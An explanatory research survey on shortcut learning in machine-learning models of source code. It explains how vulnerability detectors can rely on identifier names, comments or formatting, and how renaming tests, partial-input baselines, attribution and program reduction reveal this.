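# Shortcut learning in models of code: identifier names, formatting and other superficial cues

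## What is a shortcut in a model of code?

Shortcut learning occurs when a trained model gets its answers right by using a cue that merely accompanies the right answer in its training data. The model scores well until it is given data in which the cue no longer accompanies the answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem in general terms and gives an example from medicine. A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia.

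Models that classify source code can fail in the same way, because much of a program's text has no effect on what the program does. A code classifier takes source code and returns a label, such as "vulnerable" or "written by author A". A general-purpose language model prompted for such a label is also a code classifier. Much of the research is on vulnerability detectors, which predict whether a piece of code, usually a single function, contains a security flaw. According to *Security Is Relative* (2026), early deep-learning work treated finding flaws as a yes-or-no classification problem. VulDeePecker fed slices of related statements to a recurrent network, and Devign applied a graph network to the program's syntax, control flow and data flow. CodeBERT and similar models then learned general representations from large bodies of code before being trained to find flaws.

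### One function, taken apart

A vulnerability detector might receive this C function:

```c
1  /* Remember the name the client sent. */
2  static int store_name(const char *src, size_t len)
3  {
4      char user_buf[32];
5
6      memcpy(user_buf, src, len);
7      return add_user(user_buf, len);
8  }
```

| Part of the text | Where it is | Effect on what the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers the programmer chose here | `store_name`, `src`, `len`, `user_buf` | None, if every occurrence changes together |
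| Names defined elsewhere | `memcpy`, `add_user` | They select the code that runs |
| Layout | Indentation, line breaks, the blank line 5 | None in C |
| Comment | Line 1 | None |
| Executed operations | Reserve 32 bytes, copy `len` bytes into them, call `add_user`, return its result | All of it |

The flaw is on line 6. The function allocates 32 bytes and then copies `len` bytes into them without checking that they fit. If a client sends 40 bytes, the last eight overwrite neighbouring memory, which an attacker can sometimes exploit. Adding one line before the copy fixes this: `if (len > sizeof(user_buf)) return -1;`.

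Here is the function again, with anonymous names (placeholders that remove the meaning of the original identifiers), no comment and a different layout:

```c
static int func0(const char *var0, size_t var1) {
  char var2[32]; memcpy(var2, var0, var1);
  return add_user(var2, var1); }
```

The renamed program does what the original does, including its flaw, because a C compiler needs the spelling of a local name only to match each use with its declaration. If the declaration and all its uses change together to a name that isn't already taken, the matches stay the same. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, require this in their renaming experiments and verify that nothing else in the program's syntax tree has changed.

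They also exclude cases where renaming can break the program. A running Java or Python program can look up a method by a string that contains its name (reflection), and renaming the method breaks the lookup. `memcpy` and `add_user` are defined outside the function, so a renamed call would reach the wrong code or none at all. `store_name` can be renamed along with its callers because `static` confines it to its own file, where an editor can find them all.

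A semantics-preserving transformation is an edit that changes how code looks but not what it does. *NatGen* (2022) explains that such edits are possible because source code has two channels, a formal one for compilers and interpreters and a natural one, made of names and comments, for people. Layout usually belongs to the natural channel, but in Python whitespace is part of the program's meaning, as Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2017) note in *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness*. The natural channel is also large. Identifiers make up about a third of the tokens and about two thirds of the characters in large open-source projects, according to earlier research cited by Avidan and Feitelson in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*.

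### Core features, artifacts and shortcuts

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, work on the choice of optimisation algorithms, but their definition of a shortcut carries over to code unchanged. Split the model's input into a core feature *c* and a spurious feature *s*, and let *y* be the label. Then:

- in training, P(*y* | *c*, *s*) ≠ P(*y* | *c*)
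- in deployment, P(*y* | *c*, *s*) = P(*y* | *c*)

In the training data, the spurious feature *s* adds information about the label beyond what the core feature *c* provides, but in deployment it adds none. Shortcut learning means that the model relies on *s* anyway. In the example, *c* is whether the code checks the length before it copies, and *s* is the buffer's name. If the name still added information in deployment, it would be good evidence and not a shortcut.

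A core feature is a property of the code that is relevant to the right answer wherever the code comes from. It doesn't have to match the right answer every time. For example, a missing length check in `store_name` does no harm if the caller has already checked the length. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) use a stricter definition in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, where a core feature must match the label without exception. They prove that any model with some right and some wrong answers has a shortcut relative to that feature. The theorem is sound, but the definition is too strict to be much use for vulnerability detection, because almost every detector makes mistakes and some of those mistakes come simply from a lack of information.

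Which features count as core also depends on the label. The name `user_buf` doesn't affect whether a function overwrites memory, but it may help considerably in identifying who wrote it.

Geirhos and colleagues also distinguish the opportunity for a shortcut, which lies in the data, from the decision rule that a model ends up with. For code, the corresponding terms are artifact and shortcut. An artifact is a regularity that comes from how a dataset was collected, labelled or processed. Suppose the flawed examples come mostly from a project whose programmers write `user_buf`, and the sound ones from a project whose programmers write `out`. The link between name and label is then an artifact, and it exists before any model is trained. It becomes a shortcut only in a model whose predictions depend on it. Two models trained on the same data may differ in this, so inspecting the dataset can show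 that a shortcut is possible but not that a given model uses it.

Artifacts do not have to involve names. *VISION* (2025) gives a C example in which the flaw is an array index that is never checked against the array's bounds, and the potentially spurious cue is the ordinary statement that fetches the index from a configuration record. Opportunities for shortcuts can also arise in carefully collected data. Geirhos and colleagues' best-known example is a network that recognises cows by the grass under them, and cows do stand on grass most of the time.

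### What the shortcut costs: a worked example

Suppose half the functions in a training set are flawed. The name of a function's buffer predicts the correct label 95% of the time, and the presence or absence of a length check predicts it 85% of the time. In deployment, the functions come from new projects with different naming habits, so the name is right only 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the check is still right 85% of the time. Suppose also that the two cues err independently within each class. The counts for 2,000 functions are as follows.

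| Functions out of 2,000 | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues point to the right label | 1,615 | 850 |
| Only the name does | 285 | 150 |
| Only the check does | 85 | 850 |
| Neither does | 15 | 150 |
| Right answers from following the name | 1,900 (95%) | 1,000 (50%) |
| Right answers from following the check | 1,700 (85%) | 1,700 (85%) |

A learner that can use only one cue and minimizes training errors will choose the name. Its accuracy falls from 95% to 50% in deployment, where the check would have given 85%. The shortcut therefore lowers deployment accuracy by 35 percentage points, or 700 more wrong verdicts in 2,000.

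The best rule that uses both cues gives the same verdicts as the rule that uses the name alone. The cues disagree on 370 training functions, and the name is right on 285 of them (77%), so a learner minimises training error by following the name whenever they disagree. The check only adds confidence where the cues agree, and there the verdict is right 99% of the time in training (1,615 of 1,630) but only 85% of the time in deployment.

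Ordinary testing doesn't reveal this, because the training and test sets are usually made by randomly splitting one collection, so both contain the artifact. The test score would be near 95%.

### Why a weaker cue can still win

In that example, the name was the better predictor on the training data. Networks can also rely on a cue that is the worse predictor even in training. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) explain this in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* by distinguishing a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the training label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input.

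To vary the two independently, they built artificial datasets. Each example had a core value and a shortcut value, both drawn at random around a centre that depended on the class, and a random projection mixed the two values into a list of 100 numbers. They made a value more available by amplifying it, which stands for a cue that is large or often repeated. They made it less available by "nesting" it, or passing it through further nonlinear layers that a model would have to undo. They then compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data, and defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's reliance on it. The subtraction is needed because some reliance on a correlated cue can be rational.

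When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified 64 times relative to the core feature, the networks were still biased towards it, even though it was right only 85% of the time and the core feature was right 90% of the time. This bias grew with more layers. Linear models showed very little of it, but a single hidden layer with a standard nonlinear activation was enough to produce it.

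Hermann and colleagues also derive the effect mathematically for wide two-layer networks, under simplifying approximations. Let *a* be a feature's amplification and μ the distance of the class centres from zero, which rises with predictivity. A linear network shows no bias towards available features, but a network with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *a*μ. High enough availability can therefore make up for lower predictivity.

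The same pattern held for images, where a standard network relied on the larger of two coloured shapes even when the smaller one was the better predictor. In photographs of birds, the background influenced the network more than its predictive value justified, even though the bird indicated the label 99% of the time. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network more accurate on birds with mismatched backgrounds.

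None of these experiments used code, so applying their results to code is an inference, though an easy one. The name `user_buf` appears three times in eight lines. To detect the missing length check, a model has to connect the size on line 4 with the copy on line 6 and establish that no comparison comes between them. That is much closer to the nested case.

A model's reliance on a shortcut can change during training. Li and colleagues trained networks on images of digits whose colour correlated with the label. The networks learned to use the colour almost at once and came to rely mainly on the digit only later. Smaller training batches reduced the bias towards colour, and random noise in the images increased it. The researchers' theoretical explanation makes the strong assumption that the network has separate parts for the two features, but the measurements suggest that a model does not always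 keep relying on a shortcut it has learned. Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large datasets usually still contain shortcut opportunities, so enlarging a dataset does not by itself prevent shortcut learning.

### The case for trusting names

A reasonable objection is that this concern about names is excessive, because programmers choose names to tell other programmers what the code does, and the names are mostly accurate. The underlying idea is what Allamanis and colleagues call the naturalness hypothesis, which holds that software is a form of human communication, that large bodies of code have statistical regularities like those of ordinary language, and that tools can make use of them. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) reports estimates that code is 8 to 16 times more predictable than English.

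Some of this predictability is related to defects. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) examined 8,296 bug-fixing changes from ten projects and found that the buggy code was significantly less probable under language models. Training on names also seems to help detectors. *DiverseVul* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023) compared eleven designs of vulnerability detector. One small model, trained to predict variable and function names before it was trained on vulnerabilities, had an F1 score (explained below) on average 8 points higher than models twice its size without prior training on code. The comparison does not isolate the effect of names from the rest of that training, but it gives little support for withholding names from models.

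People also rely on names. Schankin, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, asked 88 Java developers to find errors in short programs. The developers found semantic errors about 14% faster when the programs used descriptive names instead of short ones. Descriptive names gave no advantage for syntax errors, which developers can spot without understanding the program.

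Bad names also mislead people. *Exploring Code Comprehension in Scientific Programming* (2025) surveyed research scientists, and 50 of 57 respondents reported that identifier names sometimes or often led them to misunderstand code or make errors. Avidan and Feitelson gave nine professional developers six methods from widely used Java libraries, either with the original variable names or with single letters that the experimenters later replaced with the originals. Developers understood three of the methods clearly faster with the original names. But in a method called `replaceChars`, the parameter names suggested that the code replaced one string with another, when it actually replaces individual characters. Three of the four developers who had the names from the start made this mistake, and only one of them corrected himself after studying the code further. Everyone who started with single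 letters got it right. The sample was very small, but the methods came from production code and the experimenters had not picked them for their bad names.

A model can therefore use names legitimately, and its accuracy may drop when someone removes them only because it has lost useful evidence. Shen and colleagues concede this, describing the information in names as "often useful rather than spurious by default". A model overuses names if it no longer reaches the right conclusion when a name conflicts with what the program does. For example, renaming `user_buf` to `checked_copy` without adding a check leaves the function as dangerous as before, while adding the check and keeping the old name removes the overflow. A sound detector reports the overflow only when the check is missing. The developer who corrected himself passed a test of this kind, but language models often fail because misleading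 names tend to bias their answers towards what the names suggest.

### Datasets and scores

Research on vulnerability detectors repeatedly uses four collections of C and C++ code. The first three contain code from real projects, and most of their labels come from the patches that fixed the flaws.

- Big-Vul holds 3,754 vulnerabilities of 91 types from 348 GitHub projects; Fan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries*, assembled it from CVE, the public register of known flaws.
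- Devign, which shares its name with the model, consists of functions from FFmpeg and QEMU, with labels from three security researchers who reviewed the code changes by hand.
- DiverseVul, by Chen and colleagues, has 18,945 vulnerable and 330,492 non-vulnerable functions from 797 projects.
- SARD is a public archive of more than 450,000 buggy programs in five languages, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute that runs it; its Juliet suite contains artificial test cases that the National Security Agency wrote for testing code-analysis tools.

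Plain accuracy is a poor measure on data like these. About 95% of the functions in DiverseVul are not vulnerable, so a detector that labelled every function safe would be 95% accurate. Researchers therefore tend to report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of flaws that the detector finds). Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, is the other common choice. That detector would have an F1 score of zero and a balanced accuracy of 50%, which is what random guessing would achieve on the second measure.

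Balanced accuracy and F1 can give quite different impressions of the same model. The best detector in Chen and colleagues' study found 43.3% of the flaws and raised false alarms on 3.5% of the sound functions. Its balanced accuracy works out at about 70%, while its F1 score was 47.2%. F1 also depends on the proportion of flawed functions in the data. If half the functions are flawed, a program that labels everything "vulnerable" without examining the code has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 score of 67%.

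## How can one tell which features a code model uses?

A detector that relies on a buffer's name can have the same F1 score as one that uses the length check, if both cues predict the label in the test set. To find out which one a model uses, researchers change the cue and see how the output responds, train another model on the cue alone, trace the output back to particular lines, or delete code until the output changes.

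### Changing one cue at a time

The most direct test is an intervention, in which an experimenter records a model's predictions on functions with known labels, applies one semantics-preserving transformation to every function and records the predictions again. If the identifiers in `store_name` are renamed, for example, the right answer is still "vulnerable". If the prediction changes, the new names caused the change, since nothing else in the input is different. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) uses the same logic to test language models that judge what went wrong in a record of an AI agent's actions. It moves a cue within the record and leaves the error in place.

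A renaming test is more informative if it records both the drop in accuracy and the share of predictions that flip, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the accuracy figure. Suppose a detector is right about 800 of 1,000 functions before the renaming and 760 after it, a drop of four percentage points. The renaming may have made 40 right answers wrong and changed nothing else, or it may have made 140 right answers wrong and 100 wrong answers right, changing 240 predictions in total.

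The choice of new names also affects what a renaming test measures. Researchers who study attacks often search for new names that fool a particular model, which measures what an adversary could achieve. Shen and colleagues choose new names without using the model under test, so their results better reflect how much it ordinarily relies on names.

A drop in accuracy after renaming has at least three possible explanations. The model may have lost information that it needed, the new names may have misdirected it, or the text may simply be unlike its training data. Few programmers write functions full of `var0` and `var1`, and a model can stumble over strange text whether or not it relies on names. Shen and colleagues therefore compare several versions of each program: one with similar names, one with anonymous names, and one with misleading names from an unrelated "donor" program. If only one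 explanation were at work, the results would look roughly like this:

| Explanation | Similar names | Anonymous names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost information | Little or no drop | Drop | Similar drop, with errors in no particular direction |
| Misdirection | Little or no drop | Little or no drop | Drop, with errors towards what the names suggest |
| Unfamiliar text | Small drop at most | Drop | Drop, with the same errors whatever the donor |

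Misleading names and unfamiliar code can both contribute to a drop in performance, and the size of the drop doesn't show how much each contributes. The direction of the errors is more informative. Shen and colleagues test whether a model's output moves towards the meaning of the program that supplied the names, which unfamiliarity alone would not cause. For a yes-or-no detector, one could put names from flawed functions into one copy of a sound function and names from other sound functions into a second copy. Both copies are equally unusual, so if false alarms rise only in the first, the names from flawed functions caused the errors.

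Renaming a variable can also remove useful information, which requires a different control. Shen and colleagues use type inference, the task of predicting what type of value a variable holds, and select cases in which the surrounding code determines the type without the variable's name. Renaming had smaller effects in these cases. Any remaining effect cannot come from missing information, because the surrounding code still determines the type.

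One can also retrain the model on code with anonymous names. Suppose a detector scores 90% on the original code and 70% on the anonymous version, while a copy trained on anonymous code scores 86% on that version. At least 16 of the 20 lost points were avoidable, because the rest of the code held enough evidence and the first detector did not use it. The other four were probably lost because anonymizing the names removed information. This control does not show whether the first detector relied on names or was just unfamiliar with anonymous ones, so it complements the test of direction.

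An intervention also tests only the cue that the experimenter thought of. A detector that is unaffected by renaming identifiers may still depend on indentation. Paired tests avoid this problem by changing the core feature, which is the flaw itself. If a detector gives the same answer for a flawed function and its repaired version, it has missed the flaw, whatever cues it used.

### Training a model on part of the input

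A partial-input baseline can reveal superficial cues in a dataset before anyone examines a detector. The experimenter removes whatever a model would need to solve the task properly, trains a model on the remainder and checks whether it beats guessing. For code, the remainder might be only the whitespace, or a count of how often each word occurs. Whitespace in C cannot reveal an overflow, so if a model trained on it does better than chance, the dataset contains an artifact. A baseline trained only on identifiers is harder to interpret, because names can be legitimate evidence.

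The method comes from research on natural-language inference, where a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Doing this properly requires both sentences. Yet in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022), a model trained on only the hypotheses of a standard dataset was right 70% of the time, compared with 91% for the same kind of model given both sentences.

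Srikanth and Rudinger tested whether the second model owed most of its 91% to the artifact by rewriting premises so that the right answer changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. In one case, moving a girl and her ox from a green field to the Sahara turned a hypothesis about riding an ox in a desert from false to true. They chose cases where a simpler model had found the original answer, either from the hypothesis alone or from short word sequences, because these were the most likely to contain artifacts. On the 300 rewritten examples from this dataset, the model with both sentences averaged 73%, while a model that used only short word sequences from both sentences got 16%, so the full model was clearly using the premise. It did not always do so, since its accuracy was only 42% when the right answer changed from "leaves it open" to "implies".

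A strong partial-input baseline reveals an artifact in the data, but not whether a given model uses it as a shortcut. Srikanth and Rudinger compare a model in this situation to a student who could cheat but may still learn the subject if given all the material. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and datasets, with less reassuring results. Some models given the full input still relied on the partial cue, depending on the task and dataset. A strong baseline is therefore a reason to run an intervention, which is still needed to determine whether the model uses the artifact.

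A failed partial-input baseline doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows this by deliberately adding a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that only the combination identifies the label. A model given just one of the sentences learned nothing from the code words, while a model given both could score 100% without understanding either sentence.

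Code could easily contain an artifact of this kind. For example, the flawed functions in a dataset might come equally from a project that uses tabs and `snake_case` names and one that uses spaces and `camelCase` names, while the sound functions come equally from a project that uses tabs and `camelCase` and one that uses spaces and `snake_case`. Neither indentation nor naming style alone would predict the label better than chance, but together they would predict it perfectly.

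### Tracing a verdict back to lines

Attribution methods start from a trained detector and one of its verdicts, and assign each token a share of the responsibility. A widely used method is integrated gradients. It compares the real input *x* with a neutral baseline *x′*, such as a sequence of padding tokens, and gives component *i* of the input the attribution

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

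Here *f* is the detector's score and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real input). The method averages the score's sensitivity to small changes in component *i* along the straight line from the baseline to the real input, then multiplies that average by the component's total change. The attributions add up to the difference between the score on the real input and the score on the baseline. For example, suppose the score is the product of two components that both go from 0 to 1. The sensitivity to each component is α, which averages ½, so each receives an attribution of ½, even though raising either one alone would leave the score at 0.

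A neural network receives each token as a list of numbers, so researchers add up the attributions within each token and then within each line. They can then compare the lines that most influenced the detector's prediction with the lines that contain the bug. *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?* (2023) made an early comparison of this kind, measuring how much the features that mattered to detectors overlapped with the parts of the syntax tree that constitute the bug.

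Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, condense the comparison into a score they call Detection Alignment. Let *r* be a line's relevance to the verdict on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *g* be 1 for a flawed line and 0 for any other. Then

DA = Σ min(r, g) / Σ max(r, g)

with both sums over all lines of the function. The score is 1 if the flawed lines have full relevance and the others have none. A flawed function that the detector misses scores 0.

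The researchers trained three detectors, CodeBERT, CodeT5 and LineVul (which is built on CodeBERT), on each of three datasets: Big-Vul, Devign and PrimeVul, a newer collection whose makers tried to remove duplicates and wrong labels. They tested every detector on Big-Vul, which records which lines are flawed. All alignment scores were below 0.14 with all four attribution measures. The CodeT5 detector trained on Big-Vul had an F1 score of 93% and an alignment of 0.08 under integrated gradients; for LineVul the figures were 91% and 0.10.

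The measured alignment scores are close to what one would get by spreading relevance evenly over the function. In Big-Vul's flawed functions, the median share of flawed lines is 7%, or about one line in 14. If an attribution method gave all 14 lines full relevance, the alignment would be 1/14, or 0.07. If it gave the flawed line full relevance and every other line a tenth as much, the alignment would be 0.43.

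One example suggests that the detectors relied on calls that were common in the vulnerable functions they were trained on. A function contained an unsafe call to `strcpy`, which copies text without checking its length. A CodeBERT detector trained on Devign correctly labelled the function vulnerable, but the relevance fell mostly on other lines, particularly one with a `memcpy` call. Pintore and colleagues found `memcpy` in 766 of Devign's vulnerable functions and `strcpy` in only 36.

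Some of the misalignment was unavoidable because the detectors read at most 510 tokens, and 426 of the 1,055 flawed test functions were longer than that. Flawed lines past that limit could receive no attribution. A high alignment score also does not mean that a detector is good. The highest score under integrated gradients, 0.138, came from a detector trained on Devign with an F1 score of 10%, about what a program would get by labelling every function in this test set vulnerable.

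Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski (2025), in *Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction*, applied integrated gradients to LineVul on the same dataset. LineVul found 937 of the 1,055 flawed functions, and 62% of the flawed lines in those functions contributed to its predictions. (The abstract and conclusion imply 57%, without explaining the difference.) Although this result looks much better than the other study's, the two are quite compatible. This study counted a line as contributing if its total attribution was above zero, so half of the flawed lines would pass if the signs were random, and it deducted nothing for the sound lines that also contributed.

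In 39% of the correct alarms, at least one comment line contributed to the verdict, even though comments cannot contain the flaw. The threshold is again generous, since a long function may have many comment lines and only one needs a slightly positive total. Comments therefore often contributed to the verdict, but they may not have decided it.

Al Debeyan and colleagues then removed all comments and added the repaired versions of flawed functions as sound examples. They also dropped flawed functions that differed from their repaired versions only in comments, which cut the number of flawed functions from 10,900 to 7,716. LineVul's F1 score rose from 92% to 96%, and the share of flawed lines that contributed rose from 62% to 68%. Because the data changed in several ways, we cannot credit the improvement to the missing comments alone, but it suggests that LineVul's high score had not depended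 on them.

Attribution has two further weaknesses as a test for shortcuts. First, the "flawed" lines in these datasets are the lines that a repair changed, and Al Debeyan and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be the root cause. The repair of `store_name`, for example, adds a line without changing any existing ones. A sound detector must also use evidence from other lines, such as the size of the buffer on line 4, so credit outside the flawed line does not by itself indicate a shortcut. Second, results vary with the attribution method. Pintore and colleagues warn that attention scores, which record how strongly a network weights one token when it processes another, can be unreliable guides to what drove its output.

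Researchers can also examine a model's internal components. In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) traced how Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, classified 472 functions from PrimeVul, half of them vulnerable. They looked for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, whose behaviour differed between vulnerable and safe code. In the five heads that differed most, attention was more sharply focused for safe code, and most of these heads were in the early layers. The researchers conclude that the model detects the local syntax of safe code, such as boundary checks, and labels code vulnerable when that syntax is absent. If so, adding a useless check might make the model label vulnerable code safe, but they did not test this, nor did they rename identifiers or reformat code.

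The paper's own results also count against the claim that these heads recognise safe code. Disabling one of the five heads reduced accuracy on flawed functions from 100% to 62%, but accuracy on sound functions fell only to 95%. If the head recognised safe code, disabling it should have produced more false alarms, not more missed flaws. The experiment shows that the head affects the verdict, but not which feature of the code it responds to.

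### Deleting code until the verdict changes

Program reduction finds how little of a function a model needs to make the same prediction. It adapts delta debugging, which programmers use to shrink an input that crashes a program until only the part that causes the crash remains. With a code model, the reduction preserves the prediction instead of the crash.

Take this variant of the earlier function, with four statements that the procedure may delete:

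```c
   static int store_name(const char *src, size_t len) {
1    char user_buf[32];
2    log_request();
3    memcpy(user_buf, src, len);
4    return 0;
   }
```

The procedure splits the statements into two halves and tests each half. If the model makes the same prediction on one half, that half becomes the new starting point. If neither half works, the procedure splits the code into smaller pieces, tests each piece alone, and then tests the code with each piece removed. It stops when deleting any single remaining unit would change the prediction. The result is "1-minimal", though a smaller program with the same prediction may exist. In this example, the procedure rejects any version that does not compile.

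Suppose first that the detector answers "vulnerable" whenever the name `user_buf` appears.

1. Test statements 1 and 2. The name is there, so the answer is still "vulnerable". Delete 3 and 4.
2. Test statement 1 alone. The answer is still "vulnerable", and only one statement is left.

The remaining function declares a buffer and does nothing with it. It contains no overflow, yet the detector labels it vulnerable.

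Now suppose that the detector responds to an unchecked copy into a buffer that may be too small.

1. Test statements 1 and 2. Nothing is copied, so the answer is "safe". Statements 3 and 4 do not compile, because `user_buf` has no declaration.
2. Split the code into single statements. None of them works alone, but the function without statement 2 is still "vulnerable". Delete 2.
3. Of the remaining statements, 1 and 3 are both necessary and 4 is not. Delete 4.

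This time the buffer and the copy remain, and so does the flaw.

The published experiments usually delete tokens or characters instead of whole statements. Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, reduced programs for four models, two that predict a method's name from its body and two that find where a programmer has used the wrong variable. On average, the procedure deleted 61% to 62% of the removable tokens for the naming models and 89% to 94% for the bug-finding models before the prediction changed. In one case, a model predicted the name `onCreate` for a method from an Android app. The procedure removed almost everything specific to Android, leaving `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`. The remaining call to another method named `onCreate` was enough for the model to give the same answer, with a score of 0.79.

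That call is good evidence, as the researchers acknowledge, because a method that replaces an inherited one often calls the original. A short explanation of a prediction is not necessarily a bad one. They were concerned that the models gave the same answers, often with high confidence, after deletions had broken the rest of the program. Wrong predictions also survived about as much deletion as right ones (65% against 63% on average), so the amount of code a model needs is a poor guide to whether it is right.

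For vulnerability detectors, one can check whether the reduced function still has the flaw. Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, turn this check into a measure called signal-aware recall. They divide the flawed functions that a detector finds into TP′, whose reduced form still contains the original flaw, and FN′, whose reduced form does not. With FN for the flawed functions that the detector misses,

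signal-aware recall = TP′ / (TP′ + FN′ + FN)

Suppose a test set has 100 flawed functions. The detector flags 80 of them, and 40 of those still contain the flaw after reduction. Ordinary recall is 80/100, or 80%. Signal-aware recall is 40/(40 + 40 + 20), or 40%. Both measures divide by all 100 flawed functions, but signal-aware recall counts only the flagged functions that keep the flaw, so it can equal ordinary recall but never exceed it.

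Suneja and colleagues tested three kinds of neural network on three datasets: s-bAbI (generated C programs with buffer overflows), the artificial Juliet suite, and functions from five open-source projects on GitHub. The table gives recall, followed by signal-aware recall.

| Dataset | Convolutional network | Recurrent network | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI | 95.4% → 58.4% | 95.9% → 59.6% | 99.7% → 62.7% |
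| Juliet | 99.9% → 77.0% | 98.6% → 76.0% | 99.9% → 76.8% |
| GitHub | 54.9% → 46.2% | 61.8% → 52.4% | 69.8% → 60.8% |

The gap is largest on the generated programs, where the detectors seemed nearly perfect. Names cannot explain the gap for the convolutional and recurrent networks, two of the three, because the researchers had already replaced variable and function names in their input with fixed tokens. Removing this possible shortcut did not make these networks rely on the flaw.

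The smaller gap on GitHub code is less encouraging than it looks. Accuracy there was only 57% to 60%, and 12% to 13% of the correctly flagged functions could not be reduced at all. For the convolutional network, this was always because the functions failed to compile. A function that cannot be reduced still contains its flaw, so it counts in the detector's favour.

### Are reduced programs a fair test?

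One objection is that these detectors learned from complete functions, not fragments. A yes-or-no detector must answer for any input, so its answer for a meaningless fragment may reveal little about how it treats ordinary code. *Extracting Label-specific Key Input Features for Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, 2022) makes a version of this criticism, noting that deleting code without regard to grammar creates many "invalid and unnatural programs".

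Some reduction methods allow only valid programs. Suneja and colleagues accept a reduced function only if it compiles and the deletions have introduced no new flaw. In *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models*, Rabin, Hussain and Alipour (2022) delete whole branches of the syntax tree, so every candidate follows the grammar, compared with only about 10% of candidates from ordinary delta debugging. Their method also removed 20% more tokens on average than delta debugging, so the small size of reduced programs isn't merely a product of broken syntax. The remaining tokens also mattered in complete programs, where renaming them changed the prediction for up to 65% of the programs.

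Suneja and colleagues also argue that their measure, signal-aware recall, can be too high but never too low. The procedure may stop at a program that still has the flaw even though a smaller one without it would have kept the prediction. This is a good answer to the worry that the search is incomplete, but it doesn't address the worry that the reduced programs are unfamiliar to the detector. A program can compile and still look like nothing a person would write. One of their reduced Juliet functions contains an endless loop with an empty body and a line that consists of `(data);`. If a detector labels such code "vulnerable" by default, the reduction will lose the flaw even if the detector had recognised it in the original. Reducing functions without flaws in the same way would help to test for this, because a detector with that default would start to label them vulnerable too.

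Reduction also finds code that is sufficient for a prediction, but other code may have influenced the prediction too. For example, a vulnerability detector might respond to both the name `user_buf` and an unchecked copy, when either would be enough to raise an alarm. Reduction could delete the copy and keep the name, which would wrongly suggest that the detector had missed the flaw. *Study of Distractors in Neural Models of Code* (Rabin, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) shows that deleted tokens can matter even when the label stays the same. Depending on which of seven models was tested, 46% to 96% of programs had at least one deletion that changed the model's confidence by at least 10 percentage points without changing its answer. For the two vulnerability detectors among them, the figures were 46% and 55%.

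## How much do trained models depend on identifier names?

Juliet, a suite of artificial C and C++ test cases, is the clearest case because its function names contain the labels. Flawed functions have `bad` in their names, while their sound counterparts have names such as `goodG2B`. Some names also include the flaw's number in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of flaw types. Comments that start with "FLAW" or "FIX" describe the difference between the flawed and sound versions.

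*ROMEO* (Brust, Sonnekalb and Gruner, 2021) turned Juliet into a dataset of compiled programs and identified the flawed functions by matching names against fixed patterns. A classifier that learned those patterns would be right every time without reading any function's body, so the researchers gave local functions random names such as `lc188` but kept external names like `memcpy`. A CodeBERT classifier trained on the resulting assembly code, a readable form of machine code, still reached 96.9% accuracy.

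To check for remaining leaks, they tested the classifier on a type of flaw that consists only of a suspicious comment. Compilers discard comments, so this flaw doesn't show up in assembly code. Without a leak, the best strategy is to call all 31 test examples sound, which is right for 25 of them (80.6%). The classifier got 77.4%, so it had apparently found no other giveaway. The check is clever, but it covers only 31 examples of one of the 91 flaw types.

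Most researchers who train detectors on Juliet or the larger SARD archive seem to know that identifier names can reveal which code is vulnerable. *Evaluating Biased Synthetic Data Effects on Large Language Model-Based Software Vulnerability Detection* (Germano, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) reviewed seven earlier studies and found that six, including VulDeePecker, had replaced identifiers with neutral symbols. In *VulnLLM-R* (2025), Nie, Li and colleagues also replaced or deleted the revealing words before training a reasoning model partly on Juliet. Neither Germano and colleagues nor Brust and colleagues trained a detector on the original names for comparison, so we know that the names reveal the answer but not how much a real detector gains from them.

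Models don't always rely on identifier names that reveal the label. Wang (2026), in *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection*, prompted language models with 262 Juliet functions, and the dataset description mentions no renaming. Three models voting together labelled 91.5% of the non-vulnerable functions as vulnerable. If the functions kept their original names, the models made very little use of them.

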